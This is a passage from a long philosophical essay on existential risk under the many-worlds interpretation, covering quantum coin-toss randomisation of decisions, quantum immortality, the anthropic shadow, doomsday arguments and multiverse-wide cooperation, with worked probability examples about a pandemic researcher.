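The algebra is correct, but branches on the many-worlds interpretation do not interact, so p is the probability that our physics is wrong in just the way the plan requires. If p is one in a million, pressing B is worth an extra nine millionths of a life.

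### Two meanings of a 50% risk

The proposal's gain of 25 percentage points also depends on what the 50% refers to. *Quantum immortality* contrasts a series of coin tosses with a guess at the tenth digit of π. The tosses can come out differently in different branches, but a guess you have already written down is either right in all of them or wrong in all of them. In another of the essay's examples, someone who expects AI to destroy humanity might survive because she is wrong about the danger, which would be true in every branch, or because humanity gets extremely lucky, which could happen in only some branches.

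The wrong guess is an example of shared uncertainty, and the luck is an example of branch variation, where outcomes differ between branches with the same past. Most estimates of extinction risk combine the two. A 50% risk might mean that half of the branches, by weight, will survive. It might also mean that either 99% or 1% will survive, and that we consider these equally likely. The expected share of survivors is 50% in both cases, but splitting has very different effects, as this table shows for two independent paths.

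| What the 50% means | Survivors without splitting | Survivors with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the branches survive | 50% | 50% |
| Either 99% or 1% survive | 99% or 1%, equally likely | 99% (one chance in four), 50% (two in four), 1% (one in four) |
| Either all or none survive | All or none, equally likely | All (one chance in four), half (two in four), none (one in four) |

Sempere's figures describe the last row. In the first row, risk is already spread across branches as much as he could want. In the second row, there are survivors whatever we do, so splitting cannot change whether any exist, but it reduces the chance that only 1% survive from one in two to one in four.

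One reader doubted that the last row could ever apply. He argued that in a quantum world, an event either depends on quantum chance, in which case its outcome will differ between branches anyway, or is practically determined, in which case its probability is 0 or 1. Sempere answered that an outcome can be determined without our knowing what it is, and that his argument needs only this.

The reader then gave his own example, which uses two fixed numbers, each a million binary digits long. If a quantum coin lands heads, a machine will destroy humanity if the first number has a property that is very hard to check, such as having an odd number of prime factors. If the coin lands tails, the machine will check the second number instead. Each number has about an even chance of having the property, and whether it does is the same in every branch. If the machine checked the first number in every branch,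 the chance that humanity survives in at least one branch would be 50%. The coin raises it to 75%.

The coin raises the chance of survivors here because the two options depend on different unknown facts. If both outcomes depended on the same number in the same way, the chance would stay at 50%. If one option were fatal exactly when the other was safe, the coin would guarantee survivors. For a real decision, such as whether to fund a laboratory, we would have to know how far the outcomes of both options depend on the same unknown facts.

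### How fast histories separate

The value of splitting therefore depends on how much the branches will differ without it. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that everyday chance is quantum chance on a larger scale. They model various systems as sets of colliding balls. In quantum mechanics, a ball cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at once, so where it will strike the next ball is slightly uncertain. Because the balls are round, each collision multiplies this uncertainty.

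On a billiard table the initial uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, less than the width of a proton, but each collision multiplies it by about 70. After eight collisions it reaches the radius of a ball, and which ball is hit next depends on quantum chance. This takes 25 collisions for bumper cars and less than one for molecules of air and water, so Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all the randomness in air and water is quantum in origin.

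Albrecht and Phillips trace the chance in a coin toss to water molecules. These jostle the proteins that open and close channels in nerve cells, which makes the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a thousandth of a second. For a coin one centimetre wide tossed at a typical speed, that uncertainty amounts to about half a turn, enough to change the result. If this is right, even an ordinary coin can land differently in different branches, and the comparison with a quantum coin no longer holds. Albrecht and Phillips offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably neglected significant factors.

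Random molecular motion may also affect the weather very quickly. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) studied air near the ground in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*. The parameter for the strength of molecular noise there is only about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹. In their simulations, the disturbance passes from small eddies to larger ones, and the time it takes to reach an eddy of a given size does not depend on how weak the original noise was, whereas in ordinary chaos weaker noise takes longer to have a visible effect. Their formula gives about two seconds for eddies 10 centimetres across and 17 minutes for eddies a kilometre across.

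Simulating the full equations for air would take far too much computing power, so Bandak and colleagues used a simplified model with a single number for each size of eddy. No one has yet confirmed that real air behaves the same way. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) also relies on simplified models for the claim that molecular noise spreads this fast.

*Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election*, an online debate from 2024, is about whether these effects reach human affairs within four years. The test is whether someone who knew everything about the present, except the results of future quantum events, could predict the winner with more than 99.9% confidence. The person who raised the question thinks nobody could, partly because disturbances in the weather double about every four days. At that rate, a difference of a nanometre grows to a thousand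 kilometres in 50 doublings, or 200 days. It takes less time if small disturbances grow as fast as Bandak and colleagues think.

Chance events such as bad weather can change the result of a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. One participant calculated that two inches of rain on a single strongly Republican county would have kept enough voters at home to cut his margin by 634 votes. Other participants mentioned cancers, accidents and assassinations. One began with a 10% chance that the 2028 election would be close enough for such events to matter, and a 1% chance that they would then reverse the result. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, but the participant's own guess was 1% to 10%.

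The person who raised the question also tried to separate the predictable part of an election from the random part. Suppose that chance accounts for a tenth of the variance in the winning margin, and that both parts follow bell curves centred on a tie. Then in about 10% of elections, the random part reverses the result that the predictable part alone would have produced. No one knows whether a tenth is the right figure, but even a small random part matters when the two sides are evenly balanced.

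Over longer periods, chance changes who is alive. When the body makes eggs and sperm, it cuts and rejoins the parents' DNA at places that depend partly on the jostling of molecules. One of Sempere's readers expected this to produce substantially different societies within a few hundred years at most. A participant in the election debate recalled the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had a one-in-eight chance of all being born boys. If any of them had been a girl, the twentieth century would have gone very differently.

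### Catastrophes that most histories reach

Histories can differ in nearly every detail and still end the same way. The other side in the election debate argued that large-scale patterns survive small disturbances, and that a perfect observer would notice many more of these patterns than we do. People also resist disturbances better than molecules do, since one misfiring nerve cell rarely changes a vote, and small random changes in millions of voters mostly cancel out. This is a good reply to arguments based on individual brains, but not to arguments based on storms, which affect many voters in the same direction.

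Sempere thought that some extinction risks are attractors, outcomes that most histories reach unless someone pushes hard in another direction. He wrote that if he had done slightly worse in a school exam, the difference would soon have disappeared without affecting any decision. Quantum accidents alone could conceivably have prevented the industrial revolution, but they would have had to be very strange. He imagined a branch where chance alone prevents dangerous AI, because the first few researchers who work out how to build it die of aneurysms until the world notices and bans the research.

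Suppose that 50 groups each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, entirely through luck that differs between branches. Humanity survives only if all 50 avoid it, which happens in 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of the branches. The branches may have different governments, weather and people, but humanity still doesn't survive in 99.5% of them. Making one group completely safe raises the share of branches where humanity survives to only 0.57%.

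The strongest objection to the proposal as a way of securing at least one surviving branch is that some branches would probably survive without it. The reader who compared splitting to roulette thought there were so many branches that splitting was astronomically unlikely to make the difference between some survivors and none. Sempere agreed that this was the main weakness. His only answer was that quantum events rarely affect large-scale ones, so the branches might be much more alike than their number suggests.

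The weight of the exceptional branches matters. In a separate online argument, one participant estimated the chance that cosmic rays would spoil a calculation on a computer with error correction. If the calculation fails only when 200 stored bits flip, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², the failing branches have a weight of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. On the many-worlds interpretation these branches exist, but nobody should plan around them. The other participant argued that some process already under way might kill us, or save us, in practically every future branch. Both claims can be true, because "practically every" allows for exceptions with a weight of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰.

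Albrecht and Phillips cannot settle how much of an extinction risk is shared across branches, because they limit their claims to randomness in physical systems and don't cover a scientist's uncertainty about which theory is true. They also discuss an objection from Carroll that is similar to the case about π. People can bet on the millionth digit of π, although quantum chance has no effect on it. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the chance lies in how that digit was picked over others. But once someone has picked the digit, its value is the same in every branch that follows. The pandemic researcher is likewise uncertain about a fact that is the same in every branch, namely how lethal a pathogen can become.

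How much the outcome varies between branches probably depends on the danger. A large asteroid already on course to hit the Earth in 50 years will hit it in practically every branch where nobody deflects it, because almost nothing along its path could amplify a quantum difference. Branches can easily differ in whether a virus acquires a particular mutation in a particular animal, or whether an officer misreads a radar screen. A new technology is equally hard to control in every branch, though the country that develops it first may differ.

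### The price of a coin toss

The pandemic researcher has to decide how much expected survival she would give up to spread the risk across branches. Suppose again that one of two policies is safe and the other is fatal in 98% of branches, but that evidence now makes her 55% confident that the first policy is the safe one. If every branch adopts it, the expected share of branches that survive is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.02, or 55.9%. If she chooses by tossing a fair quantum coin, it is 51%. The coin therefore lowers the expected share by 4.9 percentage points, 49 times the gain from her pandemic programme.

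If she adds up the value in each branch in proportion to its weight, she should not accept any of this loss. She may toss a coin when she is exactly indifferent, but she gains nothing by it.

If she only wants to ensure that at least one branch survives, and fears that the fatal policy might leave no survivors, she needs far less than the even split a fair coin gives. A quantum device that selects the less promising policy in 1% of branches lowers the overall chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, which is still as much as her programme raises it. If the device selects that policy in only one branch in a million, by weight, the loss almost disappears. But natural chance has probably already produced that much variation between branches. Even the threshold in the election debate, 0.1% over four years, is a thousand times larger than one in a million.

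The case for randomising is strongest for someone who cares about the share of branches that survive, but cares less about each increase as the share grows. To her, going from 2% to 51% matters more than going from 51% to 100%. If she values a share in proportion to its square root, a fair quantum coin is worth 0.71 to her, and choosing the policy she is 55% confident is safe is worth 0.61. She would prefer the coin until she was about 67% confident which policy was safe.

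These figures assume that many worlds is true. In a single world, the coin simply lowers the chance of survival from 55.9% to 51%. Taking both possibilities into account, she should toss the coin only if her credence in many worlds is above about 33%, whereas 15% of the physicists in *Nature*'s survey named it as their favourite interpretation. (Sempere thought the proposal useless if many worlds is false, but infinite space offers some support. If her duplicates in distant regions decide as she does, and each tosses a quantum coin, about half of them will adopt each policy.)

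Other people have a reason not to randomise. Carroll imagines an experiment that is equally likely to bring everyone a great benefit or a small one. A person who cares only about equality would run it if there were only one world, because everyone would get the same benefit. On the many-worlds interpretation she might refuse, because people in one branch would receive more than people in the other. Carroll doubts that inequality between people in different worlds should matter much. But anyone who shares Price's concern for how good and bad lives are distributed could object to a coin toss that is certain to condemn half of the branches. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* adds that more variety could create a universe worse than any that would otherwise exist, which matters a great deal to people whose main concern is extreme suffering.

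Dividing the money is often a cheaper way to spread risk than flipping a coin to decide where all of it goes. Suppose the researcher has $2 million for two lines of research, and that in each line the first million lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points and the second by 0.04. Giving everything to the line the coin picks lowers the risk by 0.10 points in every branch. Dividing the money equally lowers it by 0.12 points, and no branch depends on a single line.

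That leaves decisions she cannot divide, where the options are almost equally good and depend on different unknown facts, and where the danger is mostly shared between branches. Few decisions meet all these conditions. When one does, the people making it may hesitate so long that noise in their nerve cells determines their choice, and then they will choose differently in different branches without tossing a coin.

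## Counting only the branches with survivors

Sempere wanted at least one branch to survive, but he still regarded the dead branches as losses. Some people don't count them, because nobody will ever observe a branch in which everyone has died. This idea suggests that we should expect to survive whatever happens, and that our long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Expecting to survive

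The physicist Euan Squires imagined a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement determines whether the player dies instantly. On the many-worlds interpretation, the player is dead in one branch and alive in another. If there is no life after death, the player can only observe that he is alive, so Squires concluded that the player should always expect to survive. Tegmark accepted this claim, known as quantum immortality, in 1998. David Lewis discussed it in *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?* (2004), and Papineau objected that Lewis had no good reason to change the rule that expectations follow branch weights.

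*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the claim by separating two questions. The first is what will happen, and we answer it using the weights of the branches. The second is which futures I should expect to find myself in, and only branches that contain a successor of mine are relevant to it. Similarly, someone who asks what kind of home she could give a child ignores the futures where she has no child. Understood this way, quantum immortality is consistent with the ordinary rule for probabilities, because it is about what I will see given that I am alive later.

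That answer can't guide anyone who is trying to prevent extinction. The pandemic researcher's programme raises the total weight of the surviving branches from 0.980 to 0.981. If she counts only the branches with survivors, she divides each figure by itself and gets 100% both times. A policy that left survivors in one branch in a million would also score 100%. Suppose the future is worth V, and a new technology would destroy humanity in half of the branches, by weight, and make the future 1% better in the rest. Weighting all the branches gives 0.505V with the technology and V without it. Counting only the branches with survivors gives 1.01V and V, so she would approve the technology.

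*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* includes a story much like this. Decades from now, fusion reactors supply almost all of humanity's energy. Then physicists discover that the reactors should be producing bubbles of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything. Everyone should expect to die within five minutes, but the reactors have already run for more than twenty years. People conclude that the many-worlds interpretation is true and that they live in the very rare branches that escaped. Shutting the reactors down at once would bring famine and war, so they keep them running and eventually stop worrying. The paper takes this as a reason to prefer quantum immortality, because it is the attitude that would let people go on with their lives.

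But only the survivors can get used to it. The reactors keep destroying nearly all of the remaining branches, by weight, along with everyone in them, and the survivors' calm doesn't help the people who die. The paper applies the principle only to what a person values for the sake of her own experience. It accepts that someone who wants to survive for her family's sake may care more about what will actually happen. People who work on existential risk are nearly always concerned with others, so they need to ask the first question too.

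Carroll objects that sudden oblivion is a bad prospect in itself, and that survivors in other branches don't compensate the people who die. If one of your successors loses a dollar and another wins a million, the first is still a dollar poorer. Wallace objects that the same argument would apply in a single world, where nobody experiences being dead either, yet people should still expect to die. The paper replies that only many worlds provides a survivor whose experience continues the dead person's. It argues that showing quantum immortality to be irrational would require either a hidden fact about which future person is really you or a further rule about what one may rationally value. Wallace does not claim to have a decisive argument against quantum immortality, but most philosophers of physics reject it as a guide to action.

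Even a completely selfish believer has reason to fear disasters. The cleanest form of the argument requires death to come without delay or warning, but pandemics and wars kill over weeks and leave many people injured. Suppose a disaster would kill her in branches with a weight of 0.90, leave her severely disabled in 0.09 and spare her in 0.01. Her ordinary chance of disability is 9%, but if she counts only the branches where she lives, it is 90%. Miller and Turchin, who both think quantum immortality is probably true, warn that it might mean ageing forever without being able to die. She might also outlive almost everyone else, since she could survive even if civilisation did not.

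### Lucky, or wrong all along

Miller and Turchin ask how someone who is certain of surviving should expect to survive. In their example, you guess the tenth digit of π before you go to sleep. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins and kills you unless your guess is right or all seven land heads. Your guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads.

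If you wake up, ordinary reasoning suggests that you probably guessed correctly. The probability of a correct guess was 0.1, and the probability of a wrong guess followed by seven heads was 0.9/128, or about 0.007. So the probability that you guessed correctly, given that you woke up, is 0.1/0.107, or about 93%.

If you were certain in advance that you would wake up, you could apparently do this calculation the night before. You would then be 93% sure of a digit of π just because a machine was going to threaten your life. That is absurd, because the digit is a matter of shared uncertainty and the machine doesn't affect it.

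Miller and Turchin therefore consider another way to reason. Your guess is probably wrong, but even if it is, the coins save you in some branches, and you are certain to find yourself in one of them. So you should be about 90% confident that you will survive because of the coins. Similarly, someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, but is sure she will survive, should expect later luck to save her rather than conclude that she was wrong about the danger.

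They don't consider the puzzle solved. They suggest we might have to give up estimating such probabilities, accept the 93%, or look for a "future anthropic shadow", meaning present signs of the luck that will save us later. One example is a growing risk of war over Taiwan, which could slow AI development by causing a shortage of computer chips. But they admit they haven't shown how future survival could affect what we observe now. On the usual account it couldn't, since the weight of a branch where war breaks out depends on what leads up to the war, not on who is alive afterwards.

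To see which answer works better, suppose a thousand people play the game, each with their own digit to guess. About 100 guess correctly and wake up in every branch. Of the 900 who guess wrong, about seven wake up in a typical branch. If everyone had bet the night before, at even odds, that their guess was wrong, about 100 of the 107 who woke up would have lost. Miller and Turchin accept that most survivors will have guessed correctly, counted from the outside. They think the answer from the inside may differ if a person's identity depends on the path that led to her, but it is hard to see why anyone should bet on the inside answer.

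The 93% is useful for decisions that matter only if you survive. Miller and Turchin give the example of a long-term investment. If AI is as dangerous as its critics fear and humanity survives by luck, shares in a company that relies heavily on AI might do best. An investor using the game's probabilities should give that case a 7% chance, because she can spend the money only if she survives. But someone deciding whether to switch off the machine needs the probability of dying, as calculated before the game starts, which is 0.9 × 127/128, or about 89%.

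### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of natural catastrophes from the Earth's history will underestimate it, because nobody would be here to study the record if a catastrophe had been bad enough. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that we couldn't have observed for this reason.

They illustrate this with a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. Let P be the probability that such an eruption happens in a given period, and Q the probability that humans survive it. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like ours. Eruptions happen on 500 of them, and humans survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9.1%,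 therefore have an eruption in their past, while the true probability of an eruption is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

In general, a survivor's probability that there was an eruption is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by this gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ)/Q

As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, so they conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone. If Q is 0.9, η is only 1.06, so the effect is small for catastrophes that humanity would probably survive.

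The shadow mainly affects risks that we know about from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes and, to a lesser degree, nearby stellar explosions. It hardly affects the risk of a collision with a black hole, which astronomers estimate from what they know about the stars around us. Telescopes can also count asteroids directly. In one case, selection may instead make a risk look larger than it is. According to *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), only an object within a narrow range of sizes could have caused the extinctions 65 million years ago that led to humans. If humans could not have evolved without that impact, finding it in our past doesn't show that such impacts are common.

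The problem is most serious for vacuum decay, the disaster in the reactor story. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays with much more energy have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed anything else. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid this problem by using the ages of planets. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because a catastrophe would usually have prevented later ones from forming. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

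### Survival as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow makes no difference. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he agrees that survivors will usually find fewer eruptions in their past than they should expect from the true chance. But surviving for a long time is itself evidence that the chance is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 22 periods, Jack finds traces of two eruptions in the Earth's past. That is a rate of 1 in 11 per period, so the record points to the lower chance. According to the anthropic shadow argument, he should multiply this rate by 5.5, which gives 1 in 2. The table shows how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis.

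| Evidence | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive all 22 periods | 15% | 0.0002% | 1 in 11, by about 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 1.9% | 28% | 1 in 2, by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.28% | 0.00006% | 1 in 11, by about 5,200 to 1 |

The shadow argument uses only the second row. If Jack initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, he should end up almost certain that the chance is 1 in 11, in line with the record.

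Jack can treat his survival as evidence even though he couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas compares him with Sarah, who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, so her catch is normally no evidence about small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Like Jack, she can use the evidence she has whether or not she could have had different evidence.

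Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens anyone's existence. She could have looked at Earth and found humans extinct. When she sees that they have survived 22 periods with two eruptions, she can clearly use this as evidence that eruptions are uncommon. Jack can know everything she knows about both planets. They differ only in knowing which of the two people they are, and that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so they should reach the same estimate.

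Thomas makes the same reply to Tegmark and Bostrom. If we use the fact that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the big bang, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the average time between such events is at least 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which avoids relying on survival, gives at least 2.5 billion years. Either figure makes the event extremely unlikely this century.

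### Real casualties and possible ones

Thomas's example involves only one Earth. In an infinite universe, people die out on some planets like ours and survive on others, whether eruptions are common or rare. Someone was then certain to survive, so it seems that survival can't be evidence of anything.

One answer, suggested by Papineau's argument about quantum suicide, is that a survivor learns that she herself survived, not just that someone did. Her own survival is no more probable if there are many worlds than if there is one. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that after an instantly fatal experiment, only the survivor is left for "I" to refer to, so "I am the survivor" would be a tautology unless each person has a hidden identity beyond her body and psychology.

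Jill can use the evidence without any assumption about hidden identities, because she exists whatever happens to the Earth. In a big world, only about two Jills in a million see a living Earth after 22 periods if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, compared with about 15% if the chance is 1 in 11. Seeing a living Earth is therefore strong evidence for the lower chance, and it is equally strong whether the dead planets exist or were only possible. If Thomas is right that Jack should agree with her, then whether those planets exist doesn't affect Jack's estimate either. If they do exist, the deaths on them may still matter morally, but they don't change the chance of an eruption.

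This depends on when people should match their expectations to objective chances. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) develops a version of Lewis's rule that a person who knows the chance of an event should normally be exactly that confident in it. Thomas applies the rule to people who already know who they are. Others would apply it earlier, before a person knows which person in the world she is. Learning her identity should then make her more confident that the world has fewer people, because she had a better chance of being that particular person in a small group. Thomas admits that his choice is controversial, and the doomsday argument depends on it.

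### The doomsday argument in an infinite universe

Suppose you think humanity, which has had about 10¹¹ births so far, is equally likely to end after 2 × 10¹¹ births or after 2 × 10¹⁴. If you were equally likely to have been any human, your chance of having your particular place in the order of births is a thousand times greater in the first case. Learning your place should therefore make you 99.9% confident that humanity will end early. This is the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed.

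Knobe and colleagues show that this conclusion fails in an infinite universe. If you could have been anyone in any civilisation, you were more likely to be in a long-lived one, because it contains more people. Suppose half of all civilisations are short-lived and half are long-lived, with the populations above. The probability that you live in a short-lived civilisation is 1/1,001 before you consider your place in the order of births. Learning your place multiplies the odds of a short-lived civilisation by 1,000, which raises the probability to 50%. More simply, each civilisation that gets this far has one person in your place, so half of the people in your place are in short-lived civilisations.

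However, we don't know what fraction of civilisations are long-lived, and Knobe and colleagues think the argument still works in that case. If long-lived civilisations are common, nearly everyone lives late in the history of one, but we don't. With the same populations, a randomly chosen person is 500 times more likely to have our place in the order of births in a universe where only one in a million civilisations is long-lived than in one where half are. Knobe and colleagues conclude that long-lived civilisations are probably very rare everywhere, which they call universal doomsday. This gives us a reason for pessimism about our own civilisation, since it belongs to the same group.

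Knobe and colleagues also mention that the self-indication assumption would avoid this conclusion. Under this assumption, a person should consider a universe more likely the more observers it contains, simply because she exists. Universes with many long-lived civilisations contain more people, and the two effects cancel out. But the assumption is controversial, because a philosopher who accepted it could be almost certain that whichever of two theories predicted more observers was true before anyone had done the experiment to decide between them. They leave it out of their calculation.

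*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that the self-indication assumption, which favours universes with larger populations, doesn't defeat the doomsday argument, and that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%. At that rate, the risk over a century would be about 18%, nine times the researcher's estimate for extinction. This objection doesn't affect the calculation for our own civilisation when the fraction of short-lived civilisations is known, because that calculation compares people within a single universe. Thomas's rule also blocks the universal conclusion, at least where the chances are known, since a person's birth rank would give her no reason to depart from those chances.

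### Which risks would move up

Someone who accepts quantum immortality for herself alone should worry less about instant extinction and more about disasters that leave people alive and suffering. If she cares about other people, the ranking doesn't change.

The anthropic shadow would raise the ranking of natural catastrophes that few people would survive and that we know about mainly from the Earth's history. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated natural extinction risk from the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. As Thomas explains, this record supports an annual risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. Even the higher risk is about 0.7% per century, below the researcher's 2% for extinction this century. If Thomas is right, the record is good evidence, and natural risks stay near the bottom of the list.

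If the shadow is real, we might learn much less from that record, and she might have reason to divide her attention between supervolcanoes and engineered pandemics. *A Pin and a Balloon* suggests that some human actions would also be more dangerous. A natural catastrophe might be long overdue, like a balloon about to burst, so that a fairly small disturbance such as human carbon emissions could set off runaway warming. But this argument also depends on the shadow, so Thomas's reply counts against it too.

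The universal doomsday argument would give higher priority to dangers that most civilisations face. In an example from Knobe and colleagues, the orbit of one asteroid threatens only us, so the argument gives no reason to think a collision with it more likely. But if solar systems generally form with more asteroids than we thought, civilisations everywhere are in greater danger. We should therefore worry more about how many asteroids we haven't detected than about the orbit of any one asteroid. The same applies to pandemics. A careless laboratory is a local problem, but if lethal pathogens are easy to make, many civilisations with biology like ours will face the same danger.

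This could change the pandemic researcher's reasons for her work as well as her estimate of the risk. Suppose she concludes from universal doomsday that the risk from engineered pandemics is 20% and that her programme would lower it by one percentage point instead of 0.1. If only one civilisation in a million is long-lived, humanity will probably die out soon for some other reason even if she succeeds, so Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste gives her much less reason to do the work. But her programme would now save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive today, compared with 20 million for the famine programme. She would have a stronger reason to work on pandemics than before, mainly for the sake of people already alive.

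## Bargains with surviving branches

Survivors in one branch can't send supplies or messages to another. Some decision theorists think survivors might still be able to help people in other branches, because two parties who can predict each other's choices may act as if they had made a deal.

Suppose Ana and Ben live in regions that will never be in contact. Ana cares most about saving languages and Ben cares most about saving forests, and each cares about their cause in both regions. Ana's region has many threatened forests and few threatened languages, and Ben's has the reverse. With a year's budget, each can do 1 unit of good for their own cause or 3 units for the other's. If both help their own cause, languages and forests gain 1 each. If both help the other's cause, languages and forests gain 3 each. But if both help forests, forests gain 4 and languages gain nothing.

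Under causal decision theory, Ana should spend her money on languages. She can't influence Ben, and whatever he does, languages get 1 more unit if she spends it on them. Ben reasons the same way about forests, so languages and forests get 1 unit each when each could have had 3. Under evidential decision theory, Ana's best choice depends on how alike she and Ben are. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben will choose as she does, she expects 2.7 units for languages if she helps forests and 1.3 if she doesn't. Helping forests is better whenever that chance is above two thirds. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Ana and Ben don't have to exchange promises or messages, but each must care about what happens in a place they will never see.

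### Cooperation with distant strangers

In 2017, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld applied superrationality to a big world and called the result multiverse-wide cooperation. Besides duplicates who choose as we do and share our values, a big world should contain many agents who reason about these cases much as we do but want different things. If our taking their values into account is evidence that they take ours into account, everyone can gain. Oesterheld concluded that each agent should maximise the same weighted sum of all cooperators' values instead of only its own. We can't observe what distant agents value, so we would have to estimate it, for example from how evolution shapes values and from the range of values humans hold.

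Suppose the pandemic researcher could run her programme in two ways. One lowers the risk of extinction by 0.100 percentage points. The other lowers it by 0.098 points and makes it less likely that a surviving civilisation will cause suffering on a huge scale. If she cares only about survival, she should choose the first. But if many of the distant cooperators care mainly about suffering, she should choose the second, and expect people elsewhere who work on suffering to take steps that require little effort and help their civilisations survive.

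This would adjust her work more than redirect it, because most values need a living civilisation to carry them out. Oesterheld's practical advice was similarly modest. He recommended that people here with different values cooperate, that we reflect on morality, and that we make sure our descendants, who will know more about distant agents, can act on the idea.

The correlation between people's decisions is the doubtful step. Ana knew that Ben thought as she did, but few people have considered multiverse-wide cooperation, and their decisions about it may be only weakly correlated. Large numbers partly make up for this. If the researcher's choice raises the chance of cooperation by one in a million for each of a billion strangers, she should expect a thousand more of them to cooperate. However, her choice is also evidence about people who share her aims, whose decisions probably resemble hers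 more closely. If they cooperate too, they give up some of what she wants, which could cancel the gain.

### Trading influence between universes

A bargain is also possible between moral views held by the same person. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), Wei Dai used the "moral parliament", a model that Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and trade votes, so a theory with few delegates can still win on the questions that matter most under that theory.

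Dai added uncertainty about how much life or computation the universe can support. Suppose half the delegates are total utilitarians and half care only about people alive today. All of them think the universe is equally likely to have room for 10³⁰ or 10⁶⁰ future lives. Almost everything the utilitarians care about is in the larger universe, whereas the other delegates care equally about both cases, so both groups can gain from a trade.

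| Utilitarian share of the votes | If the universe is small | If the universe is large |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 50% | 50% |
| After the trade | 0% | 90% |

If value is proportional to votes, the utilitarians' expected number of future lives rises from 2.5 × 10⁵⁹ to 4.5 × 10⁵⁹. The other delegates' average vote share rises from 50% to 55%. If the universe turns out to be small, the utilitarians have no votes left, and the parliament ignores astronomical waste.

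Our universe seems fairly small, since as far as we know we can reach only a finite part of it, with finite resources. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai's follow-up from 2018, contrasts this with a universe that could support 3↑↑↑3 human lives. That number is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and is vastly larger than Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. Dai suggests that total utilitarians should have traded away their influence here for influence in larger universes, and that it might therefore be rational for them to behave as if they had.

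The pandemic researcher's decision could depend on this. Her programme saves 8 million people in expectation and the famine programme saves 20 million, so she should work on famine if the delegates who care only about living people control her choice.

Nobody ever made the trade, but Derek Parfit's example of a stranded hitchhiker shows why a total utilitarian might still have to honor it. A driver who is very good at reading people will take you out of the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach town. In the desert you want to be someone who pays, but once you are safe in town you would rather keep your money. People who would refuse to pay tend to be left to die in the desert, which is a good reason to pay. In the trade between universes, however, nobody checks whether she would keep her side. Once she has learned that her universe is small, she could say that she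 cares about what is real, and that the large universe where she would have gained from the trade doesn't exist. Dai himself accepts that she may reject the argument.

The trading also has no natural stopping point. Whatever the size of our universe, the utilitarians could have traded their votes in it for votes in a larger possible universe. Unless there is a limit on size, or they give very large universes very low probabilities, they would trade away their votes in every universe and never use them. I would give the argument little weight for this reason, although it shows that a bargain between a person's moral views might reasonably have divided influence differently in universes of different sizes.

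The 2018 essay suggests a different way to find value in larger universes. If every mathematically possible universe exists, as Tegmark has proposed, then computers in much richer universes are probably running simulations of ours. Our descendants might escape such a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also release them out of kindness or a wish for company. Some universes might contain machines that answer questions no ordinary computer can, and if the answers depend on what we decide, our decisions would affect events there.

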